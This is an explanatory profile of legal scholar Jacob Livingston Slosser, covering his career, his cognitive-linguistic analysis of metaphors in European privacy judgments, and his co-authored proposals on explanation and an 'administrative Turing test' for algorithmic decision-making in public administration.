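# Jacob Livingston Slosser: Career and Work on Law, Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence

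## Who is Jacob Livingston Slosser, and where has he worked?

Jacob Livingston Slosser is a legal scholar who applies cognitive science to law. He writes on how judges interpret legal concepts and on what happens to administrative law when public authorities use artificial intelligence to help decide cases. He took his doctorate at the University of Kent's Brussels School of International Studies and has since worked mainly at the University of Copenhagen's Faculty of Law. He was a postdoctoral fellow there at iCourts, a centre for research on international courts, and later an assistant professor at CECS, the faculty's centre for European, comparative and constitutional law. In 2026 he described himself as research director of the Sapien Institute.

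His writing on AI is mostly about algorithmic decision-making (ADM), the use of software, from simple automation to machine learning, to prepare or make decisions about people. In *Thoughts on the Black Box*, Slosser (2022) gives the example of someone applying for a social benefit. A caseworker who has learned from past cases gathers the applicant's details, picks out the relevant ones and judges whether the applicant is more like the people who got the benefit or those who did not. With ADM, a program does some or all of that work, and may also draft the decision.

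### The doctorate and the Carlsberg fellowship

Slosser's thesis used cognitive linguistics, which studies language as a product of how people think, to examine how European judges interpret privacy law. According to the University of Kent, it traces a chain of precedent back from the "Safe Harbor" case at the EU's Court of Justice. The court ruled on that case in October 2015, and Slosser was running a postdoctoral project in Copenhagen by February 2019, so he presumably finished his doctorate between those dates.

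The Copenhagen project was Code, Law, and Language, or COLLAGE, a study of whether the wording that describes a new technology changes how lawyers judge it. Slosser applied for the money and led the work. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Code, Law, and Language* record lists the grant as a 2018 reintegration fellowship of DKK 1,262,708 (about €170,000). The fellowship's end date is less clear. The University of Copenhagen's project page, *Code, Law, and Language*, lists COLLAGE as running for two years, from 1 February 2019 to 31 January 2021, but also mentions three years of funding. Kent still described him as a Carlsberg fellow in June 2021. Either the fellowship outlasted the project's official dates or Kent's note was a few months out of date.

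He held the fellowship at iCourts, a centre that opened in March 2012 with a large grant from the Danish National Research Foundation. According to the University of Copenhagen's *About iCourts*, it studies international courts, their place in a globalising legal order and their effect on politics and society. The centre suited Slosser's interest in the European Court of Human Rights, though his approach was less typical of a law faculty. A University of Copenhagen profile from the fellowship years describes his research on how international courts frame notions such as space, causality and probability, how the Strasbourg court handles natural and man-made threats, and what linguistic analysis can reveal about feminist "shadow judgments", which are alternative versions of real rulings. He also directed the course in Legal English and lectured on the European Court of Human Rights.

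According to the same profile, Slosser was working on a book called *Margins of Error: Algorithmic Decision Making in Public Law* for Routledge's series New Trajectories in Law. It was about the introduction of machine learning into public administration, policing and other institutions of government. It is unclear whether the book was ever published. Routledge's later biographical note on him does not mention it, but that note is a single line about his posts and would probably have left out a book anyway. It is safest to treat *Margins of Error* as a planned work and to look for his views on the subject in his articles.

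### PACTA and the people he writes with

Algorithmic decision-making was one of COLLAGE's case studies, but Slosser was more involved with the subject through a second project, PACTA (Public Administration and Computational Transparency in Algorithms), where he was a postdoctoral researcher and one of two contact persons. PACTA began in January 2019, a month before COLLAGE, and ran until the end of 2022. Its principal investigator was Henrik Palmer Olsen of iCourts, who collaborated with Thomas Troels Hildebrandt of the university's computer science department. The Independent Research Fund Denmark funded the project.

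PACTA arose from a concern that Danish authorities were adopting ADM before anyone had worked out whether it was lawful. The project description, the University of Copenhagen's *Public Administration and Computational Transparency in Algorithms*, calls ADM "an untested way of producing administrative decisions" and says there was little or no research on where Danish authorities were using it or meant to use it. The team therefore planned to survey current and planned use and to conduct legal research on ADM in theory and in practice. It also planned to study trust, because an authority could follow the law and still lose the public's confidence. The team chose to focus on welfare administration, policing and criminal investigation, and general problems of administrative law. These aims do not show what the project achieved, and the description expects practical products such as legal guidebooks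 to come from later research.

In June 2019 Olsen, Slosser, Hildebrandt and Cornelius Wiesener, also of iCourts, posted a first working paper on these questions. *What's in the Box?* discusses what explanation the law requires when a computer helps to decide a case, and sets out the position that Slosser has defended since. Olsen is listed first of the four authors, so the argument is at least as much Olsen's as Slosser's.

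Olsen is the most important collaborator for understanding Slosser's work. He is a professor of jurisprudence, the general theory of law, and a co-founder of iCourts. According to Paris IAS, an institute for advanced study, he has pioneered research in computational law, which analyses legal material by computer, and has helped bring these methods to litigation before the Supreme Court of Denmark. He held a fellowship at the institute in 2023–24, with a project on algorithmic support for legal decision-making. So he already favoured using computers in legal work when he began working with Slosser, which may partly explain why the joint papers discuss how to bring ADM into public offices lawfully.

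Hildebrandt supplied the computer science. His chapter in the book Slosser later co-edited is about rule-based AI, programs that follow rules people have written down. He presents these programs as transparent and accountable interpretations of law. They differ from machine learning, the technology that usually prompts complaints about "black boxes", systems whose inner workings nobody can readily follow.

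Slosser and Olsen later wrote an article on trustworthy AI with Birgit Aasa. They also edited the 2025 book on AI as a legal entity with Salome Addo Ravn, a postdoctoral researcher at the law faculty's Centre for Private Governance.

### The assistant professorship at CECS

Slosser became an assistant professor sometime between June 2021, when Kent still described him as a Carlsberg fellow, and April 2024. His post was at the Centre for European, Comparative, and Constitutional Legal Studies (CECS), which Routledge calls the Centre for Comparative and European Constitutional Studies. The University of Copenhagen listed him as an assistant professor on the centre's staff page in May 2024.

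CECS dates from 2008. It works mainly on constitutional, EU and international law, with some political science and legal cultural studies. Its stated concern is how democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights hold up in a crisis. The University of Copenhagen's *About the centre* lists five research themes, including security, the green transition, and colonialism and constitutions. Slosser's work fits best under another, "New and Emerging Technologies". He came to CECS from a centre that studies courts, and his subject stayed much the same.

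He was also a member of the faculty's Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption group, AI LeD for short, whose contact is Hin-Yan Liu, an associate professor at CECS. The group has an unusual starting point. In the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption Research Group*, its members describe their work as "problem-finding": they do not treat AI as a problem for regulation to solve, and ask instead which legal questions the technology raises that lawyers have not yet noticed. Their topics have included

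- catastrophic risks that build up from narrow AI systems, well short of any superintelligence
- the ways AI can make human rights law less effective without openly breaching it
- autonomous weapons, and the spread of military ideas into policing
- discrimination that arises when many connected systems all optimise for the same thing.

Slosser's role in the group is unclear. He was on the membership list in April 2024, and one season of the group's lunch meetings opened with a session by "Henrik and Jake", presumably Olsen and Slosser. The group's interests are much more speculative than his. He tends to write about benefit offices and planning departments, which make many similar decisions, and the group's positions on existential risk or weapons are not necessarily his.

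Liu also led QSHIFT, a project at CECS to which Slosser contributed. It ran from November 2022 to October 2025 with about €1.4 million from German, Swiss, Danish and Swedish funders. The University of Copenhagen's *QSHIFT* explains that the project examined what might follow if quantum computers made machine learning much more powerful, and whether decisions made with such help could count as democratically legitimate. Its output included a paper by seven authors from law, media studies and neuroscience, Slosser among them.

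Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, object to how European law handles technological risk. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into categories (prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk), which requires knowing the risk beforehand. They think this is unrealistic for quantum computing because the physics is probabilistic, nobody knows when the machines will outperform ordinary computers at useful tasks, and the social effects are uncertain. They sketch a "Quantum Risk Simulator", software that would give regulators a spread of probabilities instead of a fixed score and update them as new experimental results came in.

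A regulator must either permit something or forbid it, and a probability distribution does not determine where to draw that line. Meckel and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem. They offer the simulator as an illustration and warn that relying on it could create a false sense of security. To guard against this, they recommend periodic evaluation and an oversight board. The paper also borrows from predictive processing, a neuroscience theory that the brain works by constantly guessing what comes next. This part is closest to Slosser's training, but it is unclear which of the seven authors wrote it, and the paper is weak evidence of his own views on regulation.

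### Other affiliations and present role

In February 2026, the Pioneer Centre for AI, a Danish research centre, listed Slosser among its people, with affiliations to the Copenhagen law faculty, the Information Society Law Center at the University of Milan, and the AI4People Institute. His entry still described him as an assistant professor at Copenhagen but did not give his role at the other two. CECS lists both the AI4People Institute and Milan's law faculty as partner institutions, so those two affiliations may have come from his post at CECS.

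Slosser has gradually come to put the Sapien Institute first when he presents himself. Routledge's note on the editors of the 2025 book lists his assistant professorship first, then his role as the institute's director of research. The quantum paper of July 2025 lists the Sapien Institute first, then CECS, and gives an email address at the institute. By May 2026, the heading of his profile on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, named only the institute. In the profile, he writes "I've held appointments" at Copenhagen, as assistant professor of law and cognition and as postdoctoral fellow, and gives his speciality as "rules and cognition", in both human and AI agents.

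That phrasing suggests that he no longer holds the Copenhagen posts, although "I've held" could also cover a post he still has. The university's own lists also suggest that he has left. In June 2026 the faculty's directory of people working on AI and law, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, included Olsen, Liu and the head of CECS, Helle Krunke, but not Slosser. A directory like that can easily miss someone, so the centre's staff list, which included him in 2024, is better evidence. He was absent from the University of Copenhagen's *Staff at CECS* in July 2026 and from the Danish version, *Ansatte tilknyttet CECS*, in September.

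Slosser has therefore probably left the assistant professorship, most likely between July 2025, when he last gave CECS as an affiliation in a dated publication, and July 2026. If the Pioneer Centre's entry was up to date, he left in the first half of 2026, but such entries are often out of date. No announcement confirms his departure, and he could have moved to another part of the university or kept an unpaid link with it. The only current post he has claimed in 2026 is research director of the Sapien Institute.

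## How does he use cognitive science to study legal concepts?

Judges often have to apply legal concepts to things that did not exist when those concepts developed. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Use of Cognitive Linguistics to Explore Legal Concepts* (2018), Slosser calls this a "translation problem". He complains that judges tend to deal with it using phrases like "must be understood to mean", which give the result without the reasoning.

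He borrows an example from the legal theorist Dan Hunter, in which a passenger on an overnight ferry loses his luggage and sues the company. The judge has only two precedents. In one, a hotel had to pay for a guest's stolen luggage, because hospitality includes reasonably safe storage. In the other, a railway did not have to pay for luggage lost from a sleeping car, because the passenger had mainly paid for travel. Neither precedent helps the judge decide whether a ferry is more like a floating hotel or a seagoing train.

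### Conceptual metaphor

Cognitive linguists think that people make such comparisons all the time, mostly without noticing. According to conceptual metaphor theory, which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson set out in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), people understand abstract things through more concrete ones. Someone who says that a relationship has "come to a crossroads" is treating love as a journey. Linguists call the journey the source and love the target. People apply inferences about the source to the target. Journeys have destinations, so a relationship can be "going nowhere". Many sources come from bodily experience, such as up and down, inside and outside, weight and balance.

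Privacy works the same way. If a company passes its customers' data to a foreign intelligence agency, a lawyer who thinks of privacy as a space around a person will say the agency has entered that space, and look for precedents about searched homes and tapped phones. One who thinks of data as a possession will notice that the customers handed it over, and look for precedents about consent and transfer. Slosser notes that US law generally follows the second approach, so it does not automatically protect information from third parties once people have willingly given it away. He thinks a one-off handover is a bad model for data, because a company can keep the data and combine it with other data years later, for purposes nobody agreed to.

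He also relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory. Legal tests usually define a category by a list of conditions. Rosch found that people instead judge whether something belongs to a category by how close it is to a typical member. For example, the Pope meets the definition of a bachelor as an unmarried adult man, but few people would call him one. If legal categories work like this, a precedent can fit a category more or less well, and it is worth finding out which cases judges treat as typical.

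### Tracing one judgment back through its precedents

Slosser meant the thesis, dated January 2018, as a proof of concept. He wanted to show that metaphors could reveal how a legal concept changes as courts pass it along a chain of precedent, and he hoped the method would eventually help forecast decisions. He tried it on one judgment of the EU Court of Justice, *Schrems*, also known as the Safe Harbor case.

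Max Schrems had complained to the Irish data protection authority that US law did not protect his Facebook data from American surveillance. The authority rejected the complaint because the European Commission had already approved transfers to the US under the Safe Harbor scheme. The EU court struck down the scheme and held that the authority had to examine the complaint. A central question was whether the US ensured an "adequate level of protection", which the relevant EU directive did not define.

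Slosser first reconstructed the court's legal test in the ordinary way, and found a gap at paragraph 78. There the court says that review of the Commission's decision should be strict, partly because the scheme affected so many people. It supports this with a chain of citations that leads somewhere rather different:

- *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), on an EU law about keeping communications records, where the court looked at how serious the interference was
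- *S. and Marper* (2008), where British police had kept the DNA and fingerprints of two people who were never convicted
- *Connors* (2004), on the eviction of a Gypsy family from a council site
- *Gillow* (1986), on a couple's right to their home in Guernsey, and *Dudgeon* (1981), on a law against homosexual acts.

All the cases except *Digital Rights Ireland* come from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The oldest concern how deeply a state had intruded on one or two people, while *Schrems* concerns a shallower intrusion on a very large number. Slosser found no passage where the judges explain how they moved from considering the depth of an intrusion to considering its breadth, so he looked for an explanation in their metaphors.

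He identified the metaphors using a procedure developed at VU University Amsterdam. The coder works out what each word or phrase means in context, then asks whether it has a more basic meaning elsewhere, usually a physical one. For example, "defending" an argument means talking, but the word's basic meaning involves fighting. If the two meanings differ but a reader can understand one by comparison with the other, the coder marks the word as a metaphor.

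Slosser then tagged each metaphor with its sources and targets in Atlas.ti, a program for annotating texts. For "in the light of that requirement", he entered light and vision as sources, and law, the directive and adequate protection as targets. The coding was "computer-aided" in that he did the reading and the software stored his tags and counted how often a source and a target occurred together.

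He also mapped the citations, linking paragraphs instead of whole cases. Of the 29 paragraphs in *Schrems* that cited something, 11 led to chains longer than one step, and only two of those chains were large. Paragraph 78 led to 157 passages, and paragraph 91, which is about safeguards against unlawful access to data, led to 96. None of the other chains had more than 11 passages. He used a second program, Gephi, to score each passage for centrality and divide the paragraph 78 network into five clusters. Passages scored high if they were linked to other well-linked passages. Slosser could then compare the metaphors in central passages with those at the edges.

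### What the coding found

In *Schrems* itself, Slosser found 83 sources and 41 targets. The tag for up and down was by far the most common source, with 86 instances, compared with 31 for vision and 24 for light and darkness. He concluded that the judgment is based on a spatial picture of law, then looked for that picture in the precedents.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The most frequent pairing was of up and down with protection, at 36 instances. Slosser codes phrases like "adequate level of" as up and down, and the directive that the court had to interpret used the phrase "adequate level of protection". Most of the 36 instances are probably that phrase, which the judges could hardly have avoided. Slosser himself says the result is unsurprising, because up and down are so common in human thought. Without a similar count for, say, tax judgments, it is hard to tell whether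 the pattern has anything to do with privacy. The tag also mixes different ideas, since "up" sometimes stands for authority and sometimes for an unsettled question. He attributes this to the broad categories he needed for coding.

*S. and Marper* was the most central case in the network. In it, the Strasbourg court objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the police's powers, and referred to the gravity of offences and to limits on how long the police could keep the data. Slosser thinks this language presents the intrusion as something heavy that spreads over a wide area and stays there. That would explain the move from depth to breadth, because by 2008 the judges were already measuring an intrusion partly by its breadth.

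The next most central case was *Evans* (2007), in which a woman wanted to use frozen embryos after her former partner had withdrawn his consent. European states had "no clear common ground", so the court gave Britain a wide margin of appreciation, the leeway it allows national authorities. In Slosser's reading, the judges pictured an unclear question as a wide stretch of land that the law could not see across, and a wide margin was needed to cover it. In *Connors* he found mostly metaphors of weight and force, such as the "particularly weighty reasons" the government needed to justify the eviction.

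For contrast, he examined *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), a case at the edge of the network about a gap in Dutch law. In that case, private life appears as a container and legal protection as a journey that runs into an obstacle. He concluded that the most important cases in the network share the spatial picture in *Schrems*.

One edge case is not much of a comparison, and the centrality scores partly reflect Slosser's starting point. As he acknowledges, passages close to it will naturally have the strongest connections in a network like this one, and *S. and Marper* is only two steps from *Schrems*. A simpler explanation is that "blanket" may just accurately describe a policy that applied to everyone the police had suspected. A lawyer could get from *S. and Marper* to *Schrems* without any theory of metaphor, by pointing out that both were about indiscriminate collection of data. The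 coding adds a systematic way to find such links, including ones that the judges did not spell out.

### Metaphor and the "quality of law"

Slosser applied the same approach to a narrower question in an article for the *European Law Journal*. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a state may interfere with it only on the basis of law. To meet the Strasbourg court's standard of quality, that law must let people foresee how it will apply and protect them from its arbitrary use. Whether a law meets this standard is a matter of judgment, so this is a promising place to look for the influence of framing.

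In *Components of Legal Concepts*, Slosser (2019) reports that the court's metaphors are coherent with those in the precedents it cites. They also match the metaphors in its account of the winning side's arguments, while the dissents use different ones. He says this is consistent with cognitive linguistics experiments on metaphor and judgment.

One would expect this pattern whether or not metaphors influence how judges evaluate a law. Strasbourg judgments repeat standard formulas from earlier cases, including their metaphors. The court also writes its own summary of the parties' arguments, and it knows who has won by the time it publishes that summary. Dissenters are different authors arguing for a different result.

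Slosser prefers the stronger reading. In one version of the abstract of *Components of Legal Concepts*, he contrasts his view with the idea that the metaphors are "simple judicial rhetoric". The abstract of the working paper, *Interpreting the 'Quality of Law' at the European Court of Human Rights* (2018), refers to the court's "reliance on and reproduction of" metaphorical frames, but the published abstract mentions only the reproduction. He may have dropped "reliance on" just to save words, but of the two, a study of texts can establish only the reproduction.

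### Can metaphors show what moved a judge?

In the thesis, Slosser offers his method as a supplement to ordinary legal analysis and says he is not trying to read judges' minds. But he also wants to explain why certain precedents seem to fit a new case, which is hard to do without some claim about how judges think.

Linguists disagree about how much metaphor shapes thought, and by Slosser's account most of them are somewhere between "thought is metaphorical" and "metaphor is decoration". Matthew McGlone, a critic of conceptual metaphor theory, considers the metaphor that theories are buildings, as when people say that a theory has foundations. He argues that if people really understood theories by way of buildings, they should sometimes make mistakes about which features carry over, and expect a theory to have stairwells or a sprinkler system. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs replies that conceptual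 metaphor theorists never claimed that every feature carries over. This is a fair answer to McGlone, but it makes Slosser's task harder, because finding a metaphor in a judgment does not show which of the possible inferences the judge drew from it.

Slosser also discusses Dan Simon, who works on law and psychology and comes closest to addressing the question directly. Simon's studies suggest that while people are deciding a case, the arguments for one side come to look stronger and the rest weaker, until the whole case seems to favor that side. Simon thinks this shift helps to drive the decision rather than only justifying it afterwards. If he is right, the coherence of a judgment is some evidence of how the judge reached it. Slosser accepts that the matter needs much more research. Even on Simon's account, a judge writes the final text after the shift, so the text is a poor guide to what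 started it.

It is also unclear whose metaphors Slosser coded. Several judges agree on a judgment, and the EU court drafts in French, so some of the English metaphors may be a translator's. He discusses both problems in his concluding chapter. He was also the only coder. He points out that people who use the Amsterdam procedure tend to agree with each other, but their agreement is about whether a word is metaphorical. Deciding what it is a metaphor *for* is a separate step, and Michael Kimmel, whose coding method Slosser adapted, says that grouping similar metaphors depends on intuition. Finally, Slosser concedes that judges may cite a case for political reasons, and coding their metaphors cannot rule that out.

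The coding shows how judges wrote and suggests hypotheses about why they decided as they did. Testing those hypotheses would take an experiment that changes only the wording of a case, not its facts.

### COLLAGE

According to the University of Copenhagen, Slosser planned linguistic experiments in COLLAGE, his Carlsberg project, to measure how framing affects the analogies people draw and their use of precedent. He would then test the findings on a full body of case law. His profile there lists algorithmic decision-making and genetic modification as subjects.

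In a hypothetical example, one group of lawyers might read that a program "advises" a caseworker on benefit claims, and another that it "filters" them. If the two groups chose different precedents for the same facts, the wording would be the likely cause. The second stage matters because a volunteer reading a short text is in a very different position from a judge who has heard both sides argue about what to call the program. Case law could show whether the same association between wording and precedent appears in court, but could not by itself show that the wording was responsible.

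The university lists COLLAGE as closed, and no samples or results from the experiments appear to have been published. Slosser published a chapter on the subject in 2021, *Experimental legal linguistics: A research agenda*, but the subtitle suggests that he was still setting out what such experiments should do.

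## What explanation does he think is owed when AI helps decide a case?

Slosser thinks a public authority owes people the same explanation of the facts and law behind a decision whether or not a computer helped make it. He set out this view with Olsen, Hildebrandt and Wiesener in the 2019 working paper *What's in the Box?*, and with Olsen and Hildebrandt in a revised version published in 2021.

Olsen and colleagues begin with three fears about ADM. The first is loss of control. Even when a person reviews the program's output or can override it, they may defer to it so readily that nobody is really responsible. The second is loss of dignity, because a person who could once explain their situation to another human is reduced to a few data fields, such as age, marital status and income. The third is bad data, which can lead to false or discriminatory decisions.

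They accept these fears as reasonable but think little of the usual response, which is to publish non-binding ethical guidelines. Administrative law already requires authorities to give reasons that people can challenge. This requirement deals with the first two fears better than the third, because an authority stays responsible for its decision however it reached it, and people can ask about the decision in ordinary language. But a footnote in the working paper sets aside the question of whether the underlying data are clean.

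### Parent A

The paper's running example comes from Danish social law, which requires municipalities to compensate parents for earnings they lose while caring at home for a child with a substantial and permanent impairment or a "serious, chronic or long-term" illness. In the example, Parent A applies for compensation, and the municipality refuses because it does not consider the child's illness serious.

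A legal explanation of the refusal has three parts:

- the legal basis, here the section of the social services act on lost earnings
- the facts that matter, such as the child's diagnosis
- the main connections between the two, including any interpretation or discretion.

For example, the municipality might point to a list of qualifying diseases and explain how the child's illness differs from them. Parent A can then reply that the municipality has misread the list or got the diagnosis wrong.

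A causal explanation would instead describe how the decision came about. For a human caseworker, it might cover the activity of her neurons, or her training and life history. No authority has to disclose any of this, and Parent A could do little with it, because it does not show why the law excludes the child's illness. Olsen and colleagues think the same is true of the weights in a neural network, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects the next. The 2021 version makes one exception, for a program with the legal reasoning written into its code.

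This is convincing about neurons and weights, but one can also ask which facts made a difference to the result without asking how the brain or program works inside. According to the working paper itself, a program that learns from past cases may pick up on an applicant's gender or income, or even on the punctuation in the case notes, none of which is a valid legal ground. If punctuation tipped the decision against Parent A, they would want to know that, even though a table of weights would be useless to them.

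### The human standard

Olsen and colleagues compare the duty to give reasons in six legal systems.

| Legal system | Source of the duty | What the authority must give |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Public Administration Act, in force since 1987 | The specific legal rule, the main considerations behind any discretion, and the facts that had considerable influence |
| Germany | Administrative Procedure Code of 1976 | The essential factual and legal reasons, in more detail where the official has more discretion |
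| France | No general constitutional duty, but a 1979 statute and a 2016 code | A written account of the law and facts, generally only for unfavourable decisions |
| United Kingdom | No general common-law duty, but a growing number of exceptions | Enough for a meaningful appeal |
| EU | Charter of Fundamental Rights and the EU treaties | The considerations of fact and law that determined the decision |
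| European Convention on Human Rights | Right to a fair trial | Reasons specific enough for a reasoned challenge |

These duties can be demanding. In one Danish case, a municipality stopped a sick man's compensation, citing a new health declaration from his doctor. The Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the municipality for not explaining how the new declaration differed from the old one and why the difference mattered.

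None of the six systems requires an authority to reveal the inner workings of whoever or whatever made the decision. Slosser and his co-authors conclude that ADM should meet the standard of explanation the law already requires of human officials. They add that a separate rule for each mixture of human and machine would burden authorities for little benefit.

They also say that arguments for a stricter standard are invalid because they depart from current law. This is a weak argument, since people who want a stricter standard are usually asking for the law to change. The law of 2019 was also less neutral between humans and machines than the conclusion suggests. By the paper's own account, France already required authorities to share information about their algorithms on request, though few complied. Germany, by contrast, excused some automated decisions from the duty to give reasons, an exception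 the authors criticise.

Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt gave a shorter version of the argument in April 2022 on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law. They argue that machines should meet the same standard of explanation as humans, "no more, no less". They acknowledge that this standard can be low. A refused applicant usually gets boilerplate text stating the rules, a vague statement that the application did not meet them, and instructions for complaining. They concede that holding machines to this standard may entrench authorities' reluctance to say more.

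The Danish ombudsman would probably object to some of those letters, so the legal standard for humans is higher than the one they follow in everyday practice. A program trained on an authority's old letters will learn the lower standard.

The post also limits the argument to routine decisions, where an authority handles many similar cases and relies heavily on its past practice. Examples include land use, consumer complaints and some benefits. The authors are less sure that explanation can work the same way in harder cases.

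### The administrative Turing test

Olsen and colleagues want programs to draft decisions that a human then finalises. But a program trained on old decisions will keep reproducing them, while caseworkers adjust to new policies and circumstances. If doctors started to diagnose a childhood illness differently, for instance, the program's drafts would not reflect the change. Training it on its own output would only reinforce the old patterns.

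They therefore suggest splitting the caseload at random. The program might draft 80% of the decisions and caseworkers the other 20%. An official would finalise every decision, and the program would learn from the results.

The administrative Turing test is their other proposal, which an authority could use alone or together with the split. Its name comes from Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can think, in which a judge puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a public authority, it would work like this:

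1. The authority gives a share of its cases, say 10%, to both a caseworker and the program.
2. Each drafts a decision with reasons. A standard format can make it harder to recognise the author by style.
3. A third person receives both drafts without knowing who wrote which. In the working paper this is another caseworker, and in the later versions a senior civil servant.
4. That person finalises the decision, using whichever draft is more convincing and explains the outcome better to the citizen.
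5. The final decision goes into the data from which the program learns, and the process continues with new cases.

What counts as passing is less clear. The introduction to the working paper says the test allows algorithmic decisions only when a caseworker "cannot immediately tell the difference" from human ones. But in the procedure itself, the official just picks the better draft, and nobody has to guess which one is the machine's. These criteria can conflict, for example if the program's drafts are easy to recognise because they are more thorough.

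The authors also set no pass mark and do not say what an authority should do if the program fails. Presumably the authority would send the work back to caseworkers until the program improved. As described, the test is closer to a quality-control routine than to an exam a program must pass before an authority may use it.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of the test. The 2021 version presents it as an idea that could be developed into a proof of concept. Anyone running a trial would need to set the pass mark. They would also need to prevent the program, which trains on the drafts that officials find convincing, from getting better at convincing officials without getting better at applying the law.

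### Reasons that did not produce the decision

A program can write a good legal explanation that has little to do with why it recommended the outcome. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, the legal scholars Pasquale and Malgieri imagine a benefits office that scores claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims. The score may depend on exceptions to exceptions that nobody can put into words. The office then has a chatbot write up the result in the style of earlier decisions.

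They call such explanations "misleading post hoc constructs". A claimant might rebut the reason in the letter without addressing the real one. Pasquale and Malgieri would let programs grant urgent and obvious claims without written reasons, since nobody could rationally contest a grant. But they would never let automation deny a claim that is even slightly plausible.

They argue partly that chatbots only predict the next word and so cannot understand a claim. The objection does not depend on this, because a more capable model would write more persuasive letters that could still give the wrong reasons for the score.

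Slosser and his co-authors reply that human officials can also hide their real reasons, and they doubt that an algorithm is any more to blame for this. They also think rubber-stamping a program's drafts is harmless unless the drafts are legally worse than what humans would have written. They compare the official to a translator who starts from a Google Translate draft, and argue that the algorithm's secrecy doesn't make the translation any worse.

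The comparison is incomplete because a reader can check a translation against the original, but Parent A cannot check a letter against the municipality's actual reasons. The human standard also requires more than a good text. According to the working paper, Danish law requires a truthful account of the grounds that "led to" the decision. If punctuation changed the outcome, a letter citing a missing doctor's note would fail that requirement, even if the note was missing.

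The 2021 version refers instead to the grounds that *support* the decision. A ground can support a decision without having played any part in it, so machine-written reasons can meet this wording much more easily. It is unclear whether the authors meant anything by the change, and they still say that the explanation must be truthful.

Their best defence is that the official who signs the decision can make the draft's reasons her own. She does so if she reads the file, agrees that the illness does not qualify and adopts those reasons, whoever wrote them first. Whether she does this depends largely on how much time she has. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, describes a Nevada plan for a Google AI service to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each draft, then signs or revises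 it. Unlike the official in the administrative Turing test, the referee has no human draft to compare it with, and five minutes is little time to check a hearing transcript.

Pasquale also argues that the law sometimes requires officials to do the thinking themselves. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister relied on a summary of representations about a proposed development on land that First Nations women held sacred. The judges held that the statute required him to apply his own mind to what people had submitted. The ruling applied one Australian statute, and Australia is not among the systems that Slosser and his co-authors compared. Still, it shows that a human standard can cover how an official considers a case as well as what she writes about it.

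Writing can be part of that consideration. Pasquale and Malgieri discuss law professor Eugene Volokh's test, which resembles the administrative Turing test and would let courts use AI-written opinions if expert judges could not tell them from human ones. They object that judges sometimes change their minds while writing, and that a ready-made draft removes that opportunity for doubt. They also ask how long a pass would remain valid as the law develops. Continuous testing answers the second objection well, but the first still applies whenever the official sees only the program's draft.

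### Bias across many cases

Suppose a program refused parents from one district more often than similar parents elsewhere. Each refusal letter could still cite the right section of the law and a real weakness in the application. An official comparing two drafts for a single case would see nothing wrong, and both drafts might recommend refusal if the program had learned the bias from caseworkers.

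Olsen and colleagues reply that human offices have bad data too, and that the problem with machines differs only in degree. They also expect that computer analysis of large numbers of past decisions could reveal hidden biases. Their random split of the caseload would help with this, although they propose it for a different reason. Because chance determines who drafts each case, a large difference in refusal rates between the program's drafts and the caseworkers' would probably be due to the drafter. But someone would have to compare the rates, and the comparison would miss any bias that the program and the caseworkers shared.

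In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes legally requiring US agencies to do that sort of checking. Each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording what an AI system is for, what data it uses, how it performs for different groups and how it has changed. If an update materially altered outcomes or reasoning, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects. Courts would presume the technical side of a decision reasonable if the agency had met a defined, independently verified audit standard, but people could still challenge specific flaws.

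Caputo thinks reason-giving is a poor main check on AI, because it shows only that the agency "can tell a good story". He grants that humans rationalise too. He is happy for language models to explain individual decisions, provided the agency checks their explanations against the record and against how the system treats similar cases. In Parent A's case, the municipality could add the missing doctor's note to the file and run the program again, without knowing anything about its weights. If the result was still a refusal, the missing note was probably not the reason.

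Slosser and his co-authors oppose requirements like the dossier. They favour transparency as a general aim, but not as a condition that only machines must meet before an authority can use them. The case for treating machines differently is that a biased program can repeat the same error across the whole caseload, whereas a biased caseworker affects only her own cases. Even a good explanation of a single decision does not address this, so the human standard also needs some check on the system as a whole.

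### What EU law now requires

EU law has since moved towards the middle level of explanation, between legal grounds and mathematics. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman, CK, who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the rating, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court handling her case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

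CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. The company also had to explain why its actual rating differed from the one its information implied. If it considered some of this a trade secret, it had to show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which would then decide how much she could see.

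Slosser and his co-authors would agree with part of this. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), "the mere communication of an algorithm" is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The court also shares their view that explanations exist largely so that people can contest decisions. But it requires an account of what the system did with the person's data, which a letter setting out good legal grounds would not necessarily provide.

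The ruling covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", so it may not apply to a draft that an official has genuinely reviewed. But it might still apply if the official only signed the draft. In CK's case, the phone company refused the contract and Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the rating.

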